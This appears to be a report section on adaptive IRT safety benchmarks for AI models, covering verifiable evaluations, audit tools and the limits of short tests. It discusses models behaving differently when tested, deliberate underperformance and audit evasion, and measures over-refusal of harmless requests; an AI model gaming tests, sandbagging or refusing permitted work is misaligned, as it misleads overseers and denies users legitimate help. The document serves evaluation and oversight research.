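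**Hashes published in advance.** Before the test, the tester publishes a hash of the item bank, the item parameters and the rules. Afterwards, an auditor hashes the files and compares the results. A match shows that nobody has changed the files since the tester published the hash, for example by recalibrating the items after a disappointing score. It does not show that the items are good, or that the tester ran the test only once.

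The tester can reveal some items and keep the rest secret by hashing each item separately, then hashing the results in pairs until one code remains for the whole bank. With 5,600 items, 13 extra hashes are enough to show that an item was in the original bank. The tester should add a random string to each item before hashing it, because otherwise anyone with a suspected leaked copy could use the hash to confirm that it was real.

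Committing to a random seed is not enough, because a tester could try a hundred seeds in private and commit to the best one. To prevent this, the rules can combine the tester's seed with a number that nobody can predict or control, such as the result of a public lottery drawn after the tester publishes the hash.

**Secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the owner of the machine can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to let a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other run a benchmark together:

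1. The hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, so both sides can check it.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code.
3. The hardware runs the test in the sealed area. Neither side sees the other's files.
4. It signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and publishes the statement in a public log.

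The signed statement shows that this exact model got this result on this exact test. The design also lets a user get proof that a later answer came from the model that took the test. For an adaptive test, the signed statement should also include a hash of the test path, because the prototype's test code returns only one overall result.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The system worked, but it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as an ordinary graphics processor. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which matches the cost of the same kind of processor without the sealed area.) The compressed model also scored 51.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor, so a proof about the compressed model does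 not fully apply to the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to about fivefold.

Adaptive testing would help with the slowness. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens per second. If each item used 500 tokens, a 41-item test would take about three hours, while all 5,600 items would take more than 17 days.

Both sides still have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems. The test can run on several makers' hardware so that a flaw in one doesn't invalidate the result, but each additional system is another place where the model or the questions might leak.

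**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on public questions, and demonstrates the method on several real models. Anyone can verify the proof without repeating the test or trusting a hardware maker.

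The method is not yet practical for large language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and treats the method as an option for the medium to long term. An adaptive test would reduce the number of answers to prove, but proving even one answer from a large model takes a great deal of computation.

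For now, the most practical combination is probably to publish hashes in advance and have a third party check the items and repeat part of the test. Secure hardware is worth the cost when the developer will not let anyone else hold the model. None of these methods can show that the answer key is right, that the model had never seen the questions, or that it would behave the same way outside the test.

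### Looking for unusual behaviour in the answers

The answers themselves can reveal some of these problems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested three audit tools meant to detect when a model behaves differently during a test, or when a service runs a different model from the one it names. They created test cases by instructing models to change their behaviour on every item or only on some.

Person fit needs the least information. It measures how well one model's pattern of answers agrees with the IRT model at its estimated ability. The usual statistic starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

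l = Σ [yᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

then subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means that the model missed items it should have passed, or passed items it should have missed.

Suppose a model takes five items on which it has a 90 percent chance of success and five on which it has a 10 percent chance, all with the same discrimination. If it passes all the easy items and misses all the hard ones, the statistic is 1.1. If it misses two of the easy items and passes two of the hard ones, it still has five right and gets the same ability score, but the statistic falls to −3.2.

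Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their limit at −0.87, so that 10 percent of ordinary models would trigger a false alarm. Person fit flagged 57 of the 61 runs in which a model had changed its behaviour on only some items, but 11 of the 31 runs with a change on every item, because a model that shifts all its answers in the same direction looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

Comparing the new score with an earlier one works better for such changes. A change on every item moved the score by a median of 1.69 units, and the comparison caught 84 percent of these runs with a 40-item test. Using person fit and score comparison together caught 94 to 97 percent of runs for each kind of change. The combined false-alarm rate is at least 10 percent, because person fit alone has that rate. The auditor also needs an earlier score from when the model was behaving normally.

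A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is high if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 models change their behaviour on some items. Person fit would flag about nine of them, along with 99 ordinary models, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. A flag is a reason to look at the outputs, but rejecting a model's score because of it would be unfair.

These detection rates come from a full set of 196 items, and they held up in a smaller check with 100. They can't be assumed to apply to an adaptive test, which avoids the items that person fit depends on. In the extreme case, where every item has a 50 percent chance of success, ln P and ln(1 − P) are equal, so l is the same whichever items the model gets right. Its standard deviation is then zero, and the standardized statistic cannot be calculated.

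Real adaptive tests still include some items that can produce surprising answers. A strong model starts with items that are too easy for it, and on a very steep item even a small mismatch matters. For example, with a discrimination of 3, a model half a unit above the item's difficulty has an 82 percent chance of success. Even so, the tool will usually be weaker than on a full set of items. A tester using it should add a block of items with a wide range of difficulties, which can be the same anchor items that hold the scale in place. The cutoff that limits false alarms should be based on the results of ordinary models that took the same kind of adaptive test.

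The third tool, a response fingerprint, compares a model's answers with a stored set of answers to the same items, so it can tell models apart even when their scores are equal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers to 500 items from each of 16 services and correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models. The two remaining entries seemed to be the same model under different names. The tool also detected a service whose answers had changed on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items in two months, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected from ordinary variation.

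Ordinary variation between runs depends heavily on the grader. With a stable grader, a service's marks typically changed on 2.8 percent of items when it was tested again. With a grader that marks an answer right when a text-similarity score is above a cut-off, they changed on 25 percent. An auditor therefore has to measure this variation before accusing anyone of swapping models. Matching answers cannot prove that the weights are the same, and the experiments did not include models trained to evade the audit.

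An auditor can run a short version of the fingerprint test by asking the model the items on its test path again. If ordinary variation changes 2.8 percent of marks, a 41-item path will show five or more changes less than 1 percent of the time. Pairs of models that a 40-item ability test could not separate typically disagreed on about 21 percent of all the items in the study. If the path were typical of those items, a threshold of five changes would catch a swap between two such models about 95 percent of the time. For the most similar pair, which disagreed on under 6 percent of items, it would catch a swap only about 8 percent of the time. Adaptive tests also choose items the model can barely answer, so its marks on them probably change more often than average, and the auditor may need a threshold higher than five.

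## Using adaptive scores to support safety claims

A safety score supports only some claims about safety, even after an auditor has confirmed that the score follows from its test path and that the named model gave the answers. A developer might want to claim that model A is safer than model B, that A's rate of unsafe answers is below some limit, or that A never does a certain thing.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 harmful requests, and A gives 15 unsafe answers while B gives 20. Ignoring chance, A ranks as safer. If the limit on unsafe answers is 1 percent, both models exceed it. If two of A's unsafe answers contain working instructions for a nerve agent, while all of B's are only insulting, then A has helped with chemical weapons even though it ranks as safer.

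### What each claim needs

Ranking two models requires a gap between their scores that is too large for chance and calibration error to explain. Their absolute failure rates don't matter, so the tester can concentrate on the prompts that best separate models, which adaptive tests are well suited to do.

A claim about a rate requires either a random sample from a defined population of prompts or a conversion from ability that relies on the fitted curves. When failures are rare, small errors in the curves can greatly change the converted rate. For a prompt with a = 1 and b = −4 and a model with an ability of 1, the two-parameter model predicts an unsafe answer 0.67 percent of the time. If the true probability of a safe answer levels off at 98 percent instead of 100, the rate is 2.7 percent, four times as high. That error would hardly affect a ranking if it applied to every model, but the higher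 rate could put a model over its limit.

Testing on a random sample of prompts doesn't rely on the item response curves, but the sample has to be large. If the true rate of unsafe answers is r, the chance of seeing none in n random prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate when the test finds no unsafe answers.

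| Random prompts, all answered safely | 95 percent upper limit on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single unsafe answer raises the sample needed to support a 1 percent upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers from about 300 to about 470. Even a low rate may be less reassuring than it sounds, because a service that receives a million such requests a day would still give 100 unsafe answers daily at a rate of 0.01 percent.

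The limit applies only to the population the prompts came from. A benchmark of hostile requests can give a higher rate than ordinary use, or a lower rate than a determined attacker would get.

No sample of safe answers can prove that a model never does something, although one unsafe answer is enough to disprove it. An ability score can't prove it either, because the two-parameter curve never reaches 100 percent. Even a model with an ability of 6 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of failing the prompt with a difficulty of −4. A "never" claim needs a reason why the behaviour cannot occur, such as the model having no access to the tool it would need. Otherwise the developer should make a weaker claim, for example that ten specialists spent 200 hours trying to produce the behaviour and failed.

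### How well short tests rank models on safety

Two studies from 2026 tested how well short tests reproduce the results of full safety benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six such benchmarks. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated on the rest, and compared how the short test and the full benchmark ranked the held-out models. The table gives the number of adaptive items needed for an average rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlations for a fixed subset and a random sample of the same size.

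| Benchmark | Items | Models | Adaptive items for 0.90 | Fixed subset | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

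On the five benchmarks where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it cut the cost by at least 80 percent. The fixed subset did nearly as well. Spagliardi and colleagues built it by adding one item at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the calibration models' standard errors. They recommend fixed subsets when comparability between models matters most, as it often will for a public safety claim.

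A ranking with a rank correlation of 0.90 can still contain serious mistakes. Among ten models, swapping only the second and fifth gives a correlation of about 0.89. Swapping every pair of neighbours (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) gives 0.94.

On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random selection. It reached only 0.82 with 3,000 items, while random selection passed 0.90 with about 556. Spagliardi and colleagues had answers from 29 models and held out ten, which left 19 for calibrating 11,435 items. With so few models, the algorithm was probably picking items whose estimated discriminations were inflated by chance.

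The WMDP benchmark contains multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe. A model can therefore rank as safe simply because it knows little biology.

In the second study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest, over 20 random splits. Their main measure was the error in predicting a model's full benchmark score. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful), about ten adaptive items gave an error 18 to 34 percent lower than ten random items. Model rankings based on those adaptive items had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings.

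The advantage shrank as the tests got longer. At 25 items the reduction in error was 4 to 21 percent, and at 50 items random samples predicted the full score as well as adaptive tests, or better, on five of the eight benchmarks. This fits the difference between the first two claims. A few items that separate models well can be enough to rank them, but a full score is an average over all the items, and a random sample estimates that average more accurately as it grows.

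The two studies disagree somewhat about HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues, who used more items and fewer models and looked only at rankings, found no advantage for adaptive selection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used stronger safeguards against inflated discriminations. Whatever the cause, a tester can't assume that savings reported for one calibration of a benchmark will hold for another.

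Short tests predict rates much less precisely than they rank models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built fixed 25-item tests for three broad groups of benchmarks. On a score from 0 to 1, the typical errors were 0.041 to 0.065, or about 4 to 6.5 percentage points, compared with 0.048 to 0.067 for random items. Their online summary describes the errors as about 5 percent of a standard deviation, but 25 random items could hardly be that accurate, so percentage points seem the likelier unit. An error of that size is tolerable when models' rates range from 20 to 90 percent, but it makes the test useless for showing that a rate is below 1 percent.

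### Rare failures that the algorithm seldom looks for

An item's difficulty reflects how many models fail it, not how bad a failure would be. Developers presumably train hardest against the most dangerous requests, so nearly every model refuses a plain request for nerve agent instructions, and calibration gives that request a very low difficulty.

Consider again the model with an ability of 1. If every item has a = 1, an item at difficulty 1 has a Fisher information of 0.25, while an item at difficulty −4 has 0.9933 × 0.0067, or about 0.007, which is about 1/38 as much. The algorithm will choose any item with a difficulty between −4 and 6 before the dangerous request, so a 40-item test won't reach that request unless the bank is nearly empty.

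A steeper curve doesn't help much. At a distance of five units, information peaks at about 0.018, when a is near 0.5, and falls as the curve gets steeper than that. Any dangerous request that far below the model's level therefore gives less information than an ordinary item near that level.

The IRT model predicts some of these failures. If the bank holds 200 dangerous requests at difficulty −4, an AI model with an ability of 1 should fail 1.3 of them on average, and it has a 74 percent chance of failing at least one. The adaptive test would include none of these requests and could still report a precise score. An attacker can also retry the same request. If each attempt has an independent 0.67 percent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 49 percent chance of at least one success.

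Even if the test includes a dangerous request, failing it would hardly change the score. With a discrimination of a = 1 and a standard error of 0.3, one failed item lowers the score by about 0.09. Giving a recipe for a nerve agent lowers it by the same amount as giving a mildly rude answer on an item with the same discrimination.

Preparing an item bank in the usual way can remove these requests altogether. Both studies discarded items on which the calibration models did not differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 items for this reason or because they had gone unanswered. Discarding items that don't separate models is sensible for ranking, but if every earlier model refused a request and the next model complies with it, the short test can't reveal the change.

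Binary grading also loses information about severity. Several of the benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues used have judges that rate how harmful an answer is, but to fit the two-parameter model, they counted only the safest category as safe. A borderline answer and a complete set of harmful instructions therefore get the same mark. They suggest using IRT models for graded answers. These would record severity, but the test would still select mostly items near the AI model's level.

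### Why one safety ability can mislead

Using an ability score means assuming that one number describes the model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating 134 models' abilities on each of the eight benchmarks separately. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations between the benchmarks. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent.

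The first factor is labeled refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). The third, labeled contextual harm, correlated with strictness at 0.65.

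An average can completely hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 40 percent of harmless ones averages 67.5 percent, and so does a model that refuses 60 percent and answers 75 percent. The second model is much easier to misuse, while the first is frustrating to use because it leaves most harmless requests unanswered.

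An adaptive test on a bank that mixes harmful and harmless requests could be worse than the average. Both studies used priors that keep every discrimination positive. Fitting a single safety ability to the mixed bank with such priors would probably give the harmless requests discriminations near zero, because models that succeed on them tend to fail on the harmful ones. The algorithm would then skip the harmless requests. If the fit allowed negative discriminations, answering a harmless request would lower the safety score. In both cases, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Neither study fitted a mixed bank like this for its individual benchmarks, which it fitted one at a time.

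Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how the direction of the scores affects short tests. When they averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, 25 adaptive items recovered the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores rose with strictness. The reversed average is a coherent measure of how readily a model refuses, but it would be a poor definition of safety because it rewards refusing harmless requests.

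The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for any exact number. In a separate analysis of individual items, one criterion favoured two factors, and another showed smaller gains from adding factors beyond the second. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm result and say that their names for the factors are only summaries.

Another explanation for the grouping is how the benchmarks grade answers. All four in the strictness group use a language model as the judge, and both in the contextual-harm group check answers for set phrases. The two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of automatic scorer. Some of what looks like a trait of the models may therefore be an effect of the grading method. Regrading the same answers with a different method would help settle this.

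To support a safety claim, the tester should report separate scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports both the model's performance on harmful requests and its rate of refusing harmless ones.

### What adaptive tests are good for, and what to add

The best argument for adaptive safety tests is that developers can run them often. Testing 100 training checkpoints on all 296 HarmBench items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept takes 29,600 answers, while an adaptive test with ten items per checkpoint takes 1,000. The researchers suggest using short tests to watch for changes caused by fine-tuning, a new system prompt, or quantization, which compresses a model to make it cheaper to run.

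A ten-item test can detect only large changes. If all ten items have a = 2 and match the model's ability exactly, the standard error is 0.32, so two checkpoints must differ by about 0.88 for the gap to be significant. A developer can use such a test to decide when to run a longer evaluation, but the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that safety has stayed the same.

Adaptive tests can also separate models that all do well. If one model fails 0.1 percent of a benchmark's prompts and another fails 0.5 percent, a random sample of 50 prompts has a 95 percent chance of containing no failures for the first model and a 78 percent chance for the second, so it will usually show no difference. An adaptive test moves to the hardest prompts, where both models sometimes fail, so it may detect the difference.

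The published evidence for this advantage is weaker than it looks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile conversations written by people, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95 percent of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues report that these models' ability scores ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so models with 95.7 and 99.9 percent safe answers could differ by nearly five units. Much of that gap comes from the scale. The log-odds of a safe answer are 3.1 at 95.7 percent and 6.9 at 99.9 percent, a gap of 3.8 even without item curves. Over 1,000 items, the models differ by 42 unsafe answers whichever scale is used. The top model also gave only one unsafe answer, which is consistent with a true unsafe rate of up to about 0.56 percent.

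The tester can keep the advantages and cover the gaps by adding two fixed parts to the adaptive test. For example:

- 40 adaptive items, for ranking models and following changes
- 300 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark, including the easy items that calibration would discard, for estimating the rate of unsafe answers
- 200 mandatory items that experts choose for the severity of a failure, with a person reading every unsafe answer

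On AIR-Bench 2024, this would take 540 answers, or about 9 percent of a full run. If the model answers all 300 random items safely, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its rate of unsafe answers on the benchmark is below about 1 percent.

The tester should keep the mandatory items out of that rate, because they were not drawn at random. They can count towards the ability score, but they will barely change it. Their main use is to show specific failures, so the report should list each one instead of averaging them. It is worth asking each mandatory item several times in different wordings, because a model that refuses once may still comply on the next attempt. The wide range of difficulties would also make deliberate underperformance easier to detect.

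These additions still measure behaviour only on test prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that reproducing the full benchmark with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in use. For serious safety claims, they also call for convergent evidence that the score agrees with other measures of the same trait, and predictive evidence that it forecasts later behaviour. For example, a developer could check whether models with higher scores later have fewer confirmed incidents per million requests.

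### Official guidance on benchmark statistics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on benchmark statistics in February 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* for explicitly stating the statistical model behind a benchmark result. They use generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the Rasch model, and cite estimates of item difficulty as one of the benefits.

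NIST's guidance addresses evaluations that confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Safety claims need to avoid both mistakes. A developer makes the first by presenting a ranking as evidence of a low failure rate, and the second by leaving calibration error out of the standard error.

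A developer could reasonably cite this guidance to support reporting IRT scores, but not as approval of a particular adaptive safety test. A statistical model can be sound even if the selected items missed the dangerous cases.

NIST has also drafted guidance on running automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as voluntary practices in three stages, the first of which is defining the objective and choosing benchmarks. For an adaptive safety test, this is the stage to decide which of the three claims the test should support, because a tester who wants to estimate a rate has to plan the random sample before the run.

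### An IRT score in a developer's safety decision

Anthropic uses an IRT-type score, though not one from an adaptive test, when deciding whether a model crosses its safety threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve such automation.

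Anthropic introduced the score in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic uses it to compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analysts put the break in the trend. The card warns that the score is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks and that few of them were hard enough to measure this model well.

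Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace, although a ratio of that size might suggest that the threshold was close. This was partly because, in interviews, the researchers involved attributed the gains Anthropic could identify to human work. Anthropic also argued that the slope cannot show what the new model will contribute, because it reflects work done before that model existed. The conclusion rests on evidence from outside the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't make the most direct part of that evidence fully public.

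The score played a smaller part in the September 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports a score of 161.98, with a 95 percent interval from 158.20 to 169.00, and places the model on roughly the same trend as others since Mythos Preview. This comparison was one of two checks on whether progress had accelerated, along with a set of internal measures, many of which Anthropic does not publish. The most important evidence on whether the model could replace researchers was the staff's experience of using it in their daily work.

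Anthropic relies on such judgements partly because its tests have become too easy for its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the autonomy tests had reached their ceiling by February 2026. The decision on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. An adaptive test would not have solved this problem, because it can't select items harder than those in its bank.

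For biological weapons, the Mythos 5.1 card treats automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and combines them with attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. This combination is sensible because experts can look for failures that a score would miss.

Critics dispute some of these decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the threshold assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He rejects the decision that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. A more precise ability score would not resolve this disagreement, because the dispute is over how much of the company's progress the models caused, which ability scores do not measure.
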